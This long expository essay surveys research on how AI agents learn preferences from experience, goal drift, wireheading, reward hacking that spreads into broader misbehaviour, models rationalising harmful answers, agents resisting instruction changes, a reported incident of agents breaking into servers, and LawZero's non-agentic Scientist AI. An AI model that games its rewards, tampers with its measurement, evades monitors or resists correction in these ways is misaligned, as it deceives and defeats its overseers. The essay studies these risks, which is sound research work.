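A person who knows how to apologise could write the good letter. From a few hundred comparisons between letters like hers and stock apologies, the chatbot would learn something it might not learn from a million of its own attempts. Online exploration is most useful when people can recognise good behaviour but not produce it, as with the backflip. Tang and colleagues also cite work by Tajwar and colleagues in which online training had no clear advantage when the answers the reward model scored highest were already within the range of the offline data.

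Fixed data worked better in one case in Liu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions. Imitating balanced sample answers removed slants that GRPO, which learns from the model's own answers, sometimes could not remove. We should expect this if the model rarely produces the missing opinion. A model that takes one side 99% of the time will take that side in all of eight sampled answers about 92% of the time, and the scores then do nothing to move it towards the other side. Imitation doesn't depend on the model producing the missing opinion by chance, because the sample answers already include it.

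Offline training can even make a model favour a good answer that is missing from the data. Song and colleagues describe a model that initially chooses between three answers with equal probability and represents the middle one as halfway between the others. Suppose the best answer is at one end, and the data contain only comparisons in which the middle answer beats the one at the other end. Training on these comparisons shifts the model from the worst answer towards the middle one, which is also the direction of the best answer. One such change to its weights raises the probability of the best answer from 33% to 67%, while the two answers in the data fall to 24% for the middle one and 9% for the worst.

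This works because the rewards keep rising in the same direction. If they had peaked at the middle answer, the same training would have made the model worse, and the data would have contained no sign of the mistake. A developer who relies on generalisation can find such mistakes by having people judge some of the model's own answers before release.

### Trying things out on paper

Trained models therefore don't strictly have to try new behaviour to learn preferences. They usually learn better when they practise on their own answers, and fresh judgments matter more as those answers become less like the old data. But people can supply some of the behaviour missing from that data, and the model can infer some of it.

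These experiments also require only very limited action. The agents in the 2017 experiments acted only inside games and simulators, and the later chatbots wrote text for a program to score. A chatbot can try a new apology without an internet connection or control of physical equipment. If the letter is terrible, it gets a low score and is never sent to the woman's brother. Developers can therefore encourage quite adventurous writing, although they still have to watch for answers that get high scores by pleasing the program without being good.

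Some preferences concern the results of actions, which are hard to judge from text. A person who reads a robot's plan for cleaning a boiler may approve it without realising that one step will crack the boiler. Developers who want feedback on results have to let the agent act, whether in a simulator, in a sandbox or under supervision. The risks of exploration return to the extent that the agent can affect the real world.

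The chatbot experiments also relied almost entirely on other models as judges. These judges had fixed preferences, while a person writing to her brother may discover what she wants to say only after reading several drafts. The experiments are good evidence about how a chatbot learns to satisfy fixed preferences, but they don't show whether online training would help a person who is still making up her mind.

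## Whether learning from experience changes an agent's goals

Training a chatbot to write better apologies may also change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Similarly, a household robot that spends months learning on the job, including where the cups go, may also start pursuing something its owner never wanted. Keeping a system's goals right while it continues to learn is called the *alignment stability problem*, and designers would face it even if they had got every goal right at the start.

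### How learning can change a goal

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways learning could change what an agent pursues. In *representation drift*, the goal stays the same but the agent changes its mind about what the goal refers to. For example, a robot with a fixed goal of looking after a household's pets might learn more about animals, decide that the cows in the next field are pets too, and start taking them the cat's food. Even a machine built to make diamonds, which are a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, might misread its goal once it learned about quarks. Goals that matter to people are much harder to define. An agent might begin by making people happy in conventional ways and later conclude, as it learned more, that forcing heroin on them would work better.

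In *motivation drift*, an agent comes to value its own means as ends, unlike Alice's assistant, which risked mistaking her means for her ends. Things that reliably come before a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people learn to want money, and why some keep collecting stamps while their neighbours go hungry. If a robot learned this way and its owner thanked it whenever she found the laundry basket by the stairs, it might come to value the basket's position for its own sake and keep putting it there even after she had tripped over it.

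The other danger is *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with how its success is measured. It can edit its own reward system or feed that system false evidence, as an agent that values rabbits might do by simulating them instead of keeping real ones. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.6 a day for its work, but could spend three days without reward rewiring itself and then get 1 a day for doing nothing. With γ = 0.9, working is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6 and rewiring is worth 0.9³/0.1 ≈ 7.3, so a robot that maximises its total reward will rewire itself. A robot that judges the result by its present goal predicts that the house would be untidy and leaves its wiring alone, just as one of the chess-playing agents left the bug alone.

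### Whether each safeguard worsens another risk

Herd and colleagues argue that designers can remove some of these dangers only by making others worse. Designers can stop means from turning into ends by hard-wiring the goal and having the agent recalculate how well each action serves it. But the spread of value from ends to means also helps preserve people's values when their beliefs change. A Christian who helps the poor because God commands it will often go on helping them after losing his faith, because helping has come to matter to him in itself. If serving God had been his only goal, he would have had no reason to continue. A hard-wired agent faces the same problem whenever it revises the concept its goal depends on.

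Having many values gives the robot some protection against misreading one of them. Suppose it scores each plan from 0 to 1 on twenty values and takes the average, and an ordinary day averages 0.6. If it comes to misread one value, so that drugging its owner counts as perfect happiness, the plan to drug her scores 1 on happiness and 0 on the other nineteen. The average is 0.05, so the robot rejects the plan. But this protection depends on the upper limit of 1. If the misread value could score 100, the same plan would average 5 and the robot would choose it.

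Letting value spread in this human way brings back motivation drift and also creates a risk of wireheading. New pleasures have rewarded people before, so the mere idea of an easy new one appeals to them. An agent that learned the same way might find the idea of rewiring itself appealing too. Designers can guard against this by having the agent predict the outcome of every action and judge that outcome by its current goals. This takes far more computation than following learned hunches about what is rewarding, and it doesn't stop the agent from simulating its rabbits unless the goal specifies real ones. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses hunches to choose what to think about and full predictions to choose what to do.

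The dilemma is convincing for the two designs they compare, one with hard-wired goals and one modelled on human motivation, but it is weaker as a general rule. They argue that designers who want to avoid both kinds of drift must specify the goal completely by hand, because the machine cannot use its own intelligence to interpret it. But a robot whose fixed goal is whatever its owner values uses its intelligence to interpret that goal, and its designers only have to specify how her words and actions relate to her values. This reduces the risk of drift but does not remove it, because the concepts "owner" and "values" can also drift. Herd and colleagues raise the same objection to instructions such as "Do what I mean", and add that someone could exploit a rigid definition of whom the robot should obey.

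Some safeguards also lie outside the agent. If the owner reviews the robot's conduct every month and can have it retrained, she may catch both kinds of drift and most wireheading. These reviews take time and work only if she notices the change and the robot lets her correct it, but they need not make any other kind of goal change more likely. The claim that every safeguard worsens another risk therefore holds best for safeguards inside the agent. Herd and colleagues support that claim with arguments, not experiments.

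### When training rewards cheating

Researchers have to infer changes in a language model's goals from its behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues reporting that models which had found ways to exploit their training rewards went on to misbehave more widely. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) starts from this and related findings. Models that had learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to do other harmful things, including giving bad advice, deceiving people and sabotaging safety research. The proposed explanation is that a model can take on many characters, and that rewarding one bad habit selects a character that has others. This change doesn't require a means to become an end, so Herd and colleagues' account of motivation drift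 doesn't describe it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations it was trained in. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there was a significant decline on three. In another run, all the added conversations were about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model.

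The researchers then trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the beneficial training still scored better on alignment tests than the ordinary one, although Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not yet isolated the reason. Many of the tests were OpenAI's own, but the results suggest that narrow training can improve or worsen a model's broader behavior, depending on what the training rewards.

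Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, examined what happens when later training directly rewards a model for breaking rules it has already learned. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI had released for anyone to modify, a *constitution*, a document describing how it should behave. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model had no particular preference for those cheeses or for America, so those two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The trained models almost always picked the listed cheeses and American companies.

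Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and penalised them for answering undisguised ones. After 60 steps of this training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests had risen from 8% to 82%. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and roughly caught up by step 120. When the training also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm took about as long to catch up, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

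Models with a constitution reasoned that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers. One argued that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. The reasoning could be an excuse for a habit that training had already formed, as in the private notes of Williams and colleagues' chatbots, or a sign of representation drift, in which models keep a rule but apply it to fewer and fewer cases. The first explanation seems more likely, because showing the models the constitution again did not restore their refusals.

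A separate round of training rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On one set of tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. Also rewarding them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. But on short written tasks, these models still cheated less than the original model did after the same training. Lying also rose much less in the models with a constitution after they learned to answer disguised harmful requests. These models therefore kept some of what they had learned from the constitution outside the area where training worked against it.

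The remedies tested so far have only partly worked. Khursheed and colleagues found that giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. They also cite work by Jose and Stastny in which documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack. Beneficial training beforehand seems to limit the damage, but developers still need to find and fix the tasks that reward cheating, as Anthropic set out to do after its incidents in 2026.

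### Drift during a long task

An agent's apparent goal can also change during a task, without further training. Its policy in the strict sense stays the same, but a long enough history may lead the agent to act as if it had a different goal.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in AI agents acting as simulated fund managers. Each agent was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no investment served both goals. News articles and emails then nudged it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers compared each agent with one under no pressure. If the agent without pressure put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

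The four models tested drifted by between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profits, and by between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Describing the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profits so that it could reduce emissions later, and then had to switch back by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 rounds and filled more than 90,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The agents failed more often by keeping their old profitable stocks than by buying new ones.

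This could be a means turning into an end, but further tests by Arike and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the agents were copying the pattern of what they had already done. When the researchers replaced the first phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier moves with random text, drift increased with the number of such moves. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked at the end, so a copied pattern can affect what an agent says about its goal as well as what it does.

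*Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), found that newer models did much better. Apart from GPT-4o mini, every model tested held to its goal through 30 rounds of pressure with only minor fluctuations. Each newer model was then made to take over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted for 30 rounds. Several kept pursuing the wrong goal, and others recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Most models recovered more easily in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put patients in order, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

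In another test, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 rounds, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while a version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. Someone who saw only the profits might have praised the first two agents for their stability. Copying past behaviour could explain both why these agents failed to adopt a new goal and why agents drift from an old one. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

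Some drift may be a return to what the model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes agents that had to add features to a program while obeying a constraint in their instructions. It identifies three likely influences on drift: how well the constraint agreed with the model's trained values, how much pressure the agent was under, and how much history had built up. An instruction that goes against a model's training is therefore unlikely to serve as a stable goal. All these experiments used goals from written instructions, and Arike and colleagues leave to later research whether goals acquired in training behave the same way.

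### Why practice can change a model less than imitation

In experiments, models that learned from their own attempts (reinforcement learning) kept more of their existing abilities than models that copied approved examples (supervised fine-tuning). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods under many different settings, teaching language models new skills in maths, science and the use of software tools, and teaching a robot model to pick up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on tests of earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost much of theirs.

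To see why, suppose a question has two right answers, and a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the first right answer 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers, so in the ideal case it eliminates the wrong answer and keeps the other two in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%. The model's divergence from its starting point is then log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher who always gives the second right answer, it is no more accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward ends at the policy closest to the starting model among all those that are always right.

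They also found that a model's divergence on the new task predicted how much it forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. When they chose fine-tuning examples to minimize this divergence, the fine-tuned image model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the examples the model trains on, and imitation can have the same advantage if its examples resemble the model's own answers.

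In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their tests for forgetting included two sets of safety questions, because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards. Removing the penalty that keeps a model near its reference made little difference in most of their comparisons, so the penalty does not explain the result. Fine-tuning on answers collected once from the original model still caused forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting, and takes less computation than collecting them at every step.

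This is good news for agents that learn by trying things, but most of these tests measured knowledge and skill rather than goals. The theorem also does not protect against a bad reward. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly 10% of the time, passes by cheating 5% of the time and otherwise fails. If the scoring program can't tell cheating from honest work, the nearest policy with a perfect score cheats one time in three. If the task has no honest solution, the nearest such policy cheats every time. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned through reinforcement learning to break their rules, so staying close to the starting point evidently still allows serious changes in conduct.

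A small change is not always desirable, either. A model that starts with the wrong disposition, like the politically slanted ones in Liu and colleagues' experiments, may need to change a lot.

### What remains when the teacher leaves

In most of these experiments, the reward stays available for as long as the model is learning, but a household robot may have to carry on after the person who taught it has gone. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated this with a learner on a 5 × 5 grid. It received a penalty of 0.045 for moving forward, and a caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 attempts. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square, because moving was still penalised and reaching the square no longer brought a reward. Its objective was still to get as much reward as possible,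 but it had lost the behaviour the caregiver taught it.

While the caregiver was present, a second learner trained a network to predict her rewards. After she left, it used the network's predictions as its own rewards and kept reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed. A learner that had practised with one obstacle in the grid also used these internal rewards to train itself with five. It did significantly better than one that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping a second player whose path was blocked by a boulder, and the learner kept moving boulders out of the way after she left.

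The method failed when the network had too little data to learn from. With a twelfth of the data, the learner reached the square less and less often after the caregiver left, even though its internal reward kept rising. It had found a loop of moves that the network wrongly scored as good. A post that Westover and Khandelwal co-wrote for the Redwood Research blog describes a similar problem with chatbots, which eventually learn to get high scores from a fixed reward model by using words such as "wedding" and "family". Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps, but a learner that practises alone may have nobody to set that limit.

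More data would not correct every error. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver rewarded the learner just as it moved the boulder, the learner would take moving boulders to be the goal. It might then keep moving them even when they blocked nobody's path. An internal copy of the caregiver's values keeps the learner's behaviour stable after she leaves, but it also preserves her teaching mistakes when she is no longer there to notice them. She should therefore test the copy in unfamiliar situations before leaving, as well as check that it predicts her past rewards.

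### Fixing the rule by which aims change

According to Arike and colleagues, some language models have acted to keep their existing values during training, which is a hazard when those values are wrong. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that there is a substantial probability that an artificial general intelligence's aims would change fundamentally during its lifetime. Designers would then have to create a *meta-function*, a fixed rule that guides the changing aims towards an equilibrium in which the agent's behaviour fits human values.

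Suppose the robot gives tidiness a weight of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its owner would prefer 0.3. Each week, the rule moves the robot's weight a tenth of the way towards her apparent preference. After twenty weeks the weight is about 0.37, and it would approach 0.3 from any starting point. The proposal's great attraction is therefore that the designers can get the initial goals badly wrong without lasting harm.

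They still have to get the rule and its evidence right. If the owner says "fine" more readily than she means it, so that her preference appears to be 0.5, the robot will settle at 0.5. Her preference may also change as she gets used to the robot. If it moves towards the robot's weight as fast as the weight moves towards it, they will meet at 0.6. She will then have no complaint, but the weight will be twice what she first wanted, and a robot that had started at 0.5 would have met her at 0.4. Reaching an equilibrium is not enough, because the agent may have helped to create the preferences it ends up satisfying.

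The rule also works only if the agent leaves it alone. A self-protecting planner of the kind in Everitt and colleagues' theorem will do so only if its current goals already favour letting the rule work. In that case, the rule functions much like a fixed goal of doing whatever the owner values.

For today's language models, the idea is more practical than it sounds, because training is already a rule that changes their dispositions. Attempts to steer that process have had mixed results. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiments, devoting a small share of training to good conduct improved behaviour widely. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, rewarding a model for following the constitution while other training pushed it the opposite way slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't reduce cheating. Neither group set out to test whether a model's aims would settle at an equilibrium, so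 the proposal's central claim still lacks a direct test.

Designers would probably want to revise the rule as they discovered its faults, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that this would almost certainly make the process riggable. The robot would have fewer chances to rig the process if the designers revised the rule only at fixed intervals, with the robot switched off and someone other than its owner reviewing the evidence. However, a robot that expected the review could still take the reviewer into account when choosing its actions.

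## Two opposed designs, one that learns from experience and one that never acts

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn continuously for months or years while their users keep adjusting what counts as success. Designers could hardly switch off such an agent every time they wanted to revise its goals. LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is developing the opposite kind of system, a Scientist AI that would predict and explain but never act.

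### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems are close to exhausting what they can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and reading more of the same texts would not have corrected it. People overcame such ideas by testing them. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as a machine that learns this way. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

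When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, someone usually judges an answer before anyone acts on it. An expert might compare two cake recipes and pick the one that looks better. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as whether whoever ate the cake found it tasty. Grounded rewards suit people who find out what they like by trying things, because the reward comes after the trial.

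Users would also shape the reward. Suppose a woman asks an agent to improve her fitness, and a neural network turns her request into a reward of 1 for every 10,000 steps she takes. The agent discovers that late-night reminders get her to 14,000 steps a day, for a reward of 1.4, but she sleeps badly and gives a rating of 2 out of 10. The network then adjusts the reward to include sleep. The agent drops the late reminders, she walks 9,000 steps and sleeps well, and her rating rises to 8. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. The agent pursues measurements such as steps and sleep, and her feedback determines how the reward combines them. A small amount of feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

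Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene with such an agent, and that its reasoning might be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. The agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward step by step. In the standard example of a bad goal, an agent told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern would change the agent's reward long before then, although they don't claim that this guarantees good goals.

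### Who chooses the reward

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that this plan leaves out the hardest part, a reward function that would keep a superintelligent agent of this kind from trying to kill its programmers and users. He claims that nobody has described one. In one of his examples, an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a button. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and will seize control of the button if it can.

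The fitness agent shows why user feedback doesn't settle the matter. If the agent plans ahead and pursues its present reward, it has a reason to keep the woman from complaining, just as the delivery robot had a reason to avoid its user. After a complaint she will walk 9,000 steps a day, worth 0.9 by the present measure instead of 1.4. If the agent pursues her ratings instead, it will accept any change that raises them, but it will be learning from approval, which taught Williams and colleagues' chatbots to exploit their most gullible users. Silver and Sutton themselves note that one can regard the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. In that case, adjusting the measurements that serve this objective does not answer Byrnes.

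Byrnes discusses future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get most of theirs from human text, and he expects developers to keep fixing their ordinary faults by noticing bad behaviour and adjusting the training. He also notes that an agent that never stops learning soon becomes familiar with most new situations. The exceptions are actions it can't undo and things it has decided never to try, and correcting it step by step works least well in these two cases.

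Developers can evidently build a very capable agent without first stopping it from cheating for rewards. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into Hugging Face's servers even though their training had reinforced searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools. This counts against one reply to Byrnes, that developers will have to stop such cheating anyway because an agent that cheats won't learn difficult skills.

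Byrnes thinks that a good reward function probably exists, because some clever and ambitious people have good values. He hopes to learn from human social instincts, which respond to a person's thoughts as well as her actions. For instance, many people would not enjoy admiration they had won by fraud, even if nobody could ever find out. He presents this as a research direction, not a finished plan.

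### Intelligence without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, start from the same problem as Byrnes, that nobody knows how to set an agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour. They propose building a system without goals. Scientists could use it to speed up their research, and developers could use it to check what AI agents propose to do or to help build more capable systems safely.

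*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three pillars. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, as a chess engine prefers winning. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. All three are matters of degree, and LawZero wants a system with a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two.

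Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, because people act on its answers. The design therefore depends mainly on keeping the system free of goals. Fornasiere and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A program that sorts photographs according to the evidence has no goal in this sense, but it gains one if its makers arbitrarily give double weight to photographs of cats.

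### What people say and what is true

Human writing is full of goals and mistakes, and a system trained to continue it may pick up both. LawZero's answer is *contextualization*, rewriting the training data to record who made each claim and in what circumstances. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. If someone flooded the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while a system trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who wrote the pages.

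*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. Its predictor reads two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is entered as a *communication act*, a record that somebody said something, and the predictor must also estimate whether each claim recorded this way is true. The predictor takes a question *y* and a context *x*, and its answer Q(*y* | *x*) should approach the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its starting beliefs and all its data.

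Suppose the robot's owner wrote to her aunt that she loved the painting the aunt had given her. The predictor starts with a 50% probability that she likes it. If people who like a present write such a letter 95% of the time, and people who don't like it still write one 75% of the time, the letter raises that probability only to about 56%. The predictor then reads a message in which she tells a friend that the painting is hideous. If that message is 15 times as likely to come from someone who dislikes the painting as from someone who likes it, the probability falls to about 8%. The predictor now has a good estimate of her opinion of the painting, but no goal of hanging it or throwing it out.

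An agent with this knowledge and the wrong goal would be dangerous, but here a separate part of the system decides what to do with the predictor's answer. Suppose the household robot proposes giving the painting to a charity shop. The predictor estimates a 20% chance that this will cause serious upset, because the aunt visits every Christmas, compared with 1% if the robot does nothing. The odds of harm rise from 1:99 to 1:4, an increase of about 3.2 in their natural logarithm. If people have set the limit for this increase at 2, the *guardrail*, the part of the system that checks for danger, rejects the proposal. The system's concern about harm comes from people, who choose which harms to count and how much risk to accept.

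This kind of system can learn what people value, but it may not learn what they ought to value. Bengio and colleagues would have it record "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said, and whether the person said it doesn't depend on one's view of ethics. They don't guarantee that the predictor will arrive at moral truth, even if moral truth exists. People's behaviour also remains ambiguous. When several reward functions fit the data equally well, the system should report them all with their probabilities.

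Contextualization doesn't fully answer Silver and Sutton's worry about old ideas, either. In Ptolemy's day, it would have stopped a system from treating his theory as established fact. But to find a better theory, the system would still have needed good records of where the planets were, which someone had to make by observing them.

### Proposing explanations and judging them

A predictor that only gives probabilities also needs explanations to consider. In LawZero's design, a *generator* proposes them and an *estimator* estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the owner has stopped working in her study, and the robot has to predict whether she would go back if it warmed the room. The generator might propose that she finds the study cold, that the street is noisy, or that the room has sad associations for her, and the estimator would then assign a probability to each explanation.

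| Explanation | Probability that it is right | Chance that she returns if the robot warms the room |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 60% | 80% |
| Noise | 30% | 10% |
| Sad associations | 10% | 5% |

Averaging over the explanations gives 0.48 + 0.03 + 0.005, or about a 52% chance that she returns. People can inspect each step, which they can't do with a bare number.

Fornasiere and colleagues think the generator can be creative and even misleading as long as the estimator is neutral. This seems right for bad suggestions, since the estimator can give them a low probability, but it is less convincing when the generator leaves out the correct explanation. If the real problem is that her chair hurts her back and the generator never includes this, the estimator may assess the other three explanations correctly and still be wrong about the heating.

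Bengio and colleagues expect the explanations to make goals harder to conceal. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so the explanations only partly solve the problem of finding out what a model knows.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

A system can acquire goals from training even if it never acts during training. If developers reward a forecaster for the good effects of its forecasts, it may learn to cause those effects. LawZero therefore requires *consequence invariance*, which means no part of training may depend on whether the system's answers lead to outcomes that somebody prefers. The training data stay fixed, and the system improves only by approaching the probabilities that those data support. Developers also must not choose between versions by checking which did better after release. They may add the observed outcomes to the data for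 a later round of training, but only as more facts for the system to explain.

An example adapted from Bengio and colleagues shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A counter starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. People's reactions to the system's forecasts make the counter move right with whatever probability the system announces, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A system with the goal of getting the counter to 10 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and checking its accuracy would not reveal that it was steering the counter.

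Consequence invariance would. Nothing the system knew at the start distinguishes right from left, so swapping the two directions must also swap its forecasts. In symbols,

Q(right | *z*) = 1 − Q(right | −*z*),

where *z* is the counter's position. If the system announces a 75% chance of moving right at −5, it must announce only 25% at +5. Steering towards +10 requires 75% in both places, so a system that obeys the rule can't do it.

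It could still push the counter back to 0 from both sides, because that pattern looks the same in a mirror. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's questions can express. This matters for human values because the outcomes people care about are seldom mirror images. A patient's recovery and her death, for example, differ in many ways besides which one people prefer. The formal property is also hard to verify by testing a finished system, so developers would have to build it into the training method.

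Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If predictors are set up at random and grouped by training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *R* or *C*.

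The argument for a small *R* is that a catastrophe would require many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan must pass 30 separate checks, and a random predictor has a 10% chance of approving it at each, the chance that it passes all of them is 10⁻³⁰. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but a predictor whose data wrongly suggested that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix might fail every check on that subject. Bengio and colleagues set aside whether the data are good enough to reveal the dangers, so their theorem covers hidden goals but not ignorance of those dangers.

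### Causes and correlations

The most serious objection to a system that never acts is that it may be unable to learn what causes what. Suppose the robot's owner plays music on half her evenings, and is in a good mood on 80% of those evenings and 20% of the others. The music may cheer her up, in which case the robot should play it for her. Or she may play music because she is already cheerful, in which case playing it when she is gloomy won't improve her mood.

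Under either explanation, a record of a hundred evenings will contain about 40 cheerful evenings with music, 10 gloomy evenings with music, 10 cheerful evenings without and 40 gloomy ones without. A thousand more such evenings would not show which explanation is right. But if the robot tosses a coin each evening to decide whether there will be music, the two explanations predict different results.

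| Share of evenings in a good mood | If music lifts her mood | If a good mood makes her play music |
|---|---|---|
| With music, when she chooses | 80% | 80% |
| Without music, when she chooses | 20% | 20% |
| With music, when the coin decides | 80% | 50% |
| Without music, when the coin decides | 20% | 50% |

The coin works because her mood can't influence it. Researchers call setting the music from outside an *intervention* and write it as do(music), to distinguish it from observing that the music is on. If she is cheerful on eight of ten evenings when the coin chose music, the odds that music lifts her mood go up by a factor of about 7.

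### Learning causes from records

A passive learner can sometimes settle such a question with another kind of knowledge, such as time order. If the records show that she puts music on at seven and cheers up at eight, her good mood at eight can't have caused the music. Bengio and colleagues build this in by considering only causal models in which nothing comes before its cause.

Time order doesn't rule out an earlier cause of both. Suppose easy days at work make her likely to play music and also likely to be cheerful. If each happens on 89% of easy days and 11% of hard days, with no other connection between them, the hundred evenings will look the same as before. A record of her working days would help, because on easy days she would be just as likely to be cheerful without music as with it. But this works only for common causes that somebody has thought to record.

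Accidents can also take the place of experiments. If the speaker breaks for a month, the owner has to do without music whatever her mood, and the robot's records will show whether she becomes gloomier. But the accident has to be unrelated to what the learner is studying. If the speaker broke because she turned it up too loud at a party, the month without music may have begun when she was unusually happy. Accidents tend to change several things at once, too. When the kitchen flooded and she had to work elsewhere, builders probably came as well, and she might have avoided the study because of their drilling.

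Other people's experiments are the largest source of interventions. Medical journals contain thousands of trials in which researchers randomly assigned treatments, and a system that reads the results learns about causes without treating anyone. For the owner's music, it could read trials of music and mood, but these would give the average effect over many people, and she might be unusual.

Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed that a passive learner can learn how to experiment. They trained agents to imitate recorded experts, who first tried things out to discover causes and then used what they had found. The agents took no actions of their own during training. In tests, they could experiment in new cases and use causal connections that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also generalise such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations. But all these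 systems could intervene during testing, and although they had already learned which experiments to try, they still had to carry them out to discover the effects.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes nearly the best decision across a wide range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. Their main theorem is about decisions that don't alter the surroundings, such as whether to take an umbrella. A robot that has to cheer up its owner in many different houses and circumstances can't rely on a correlation between music and good moods.

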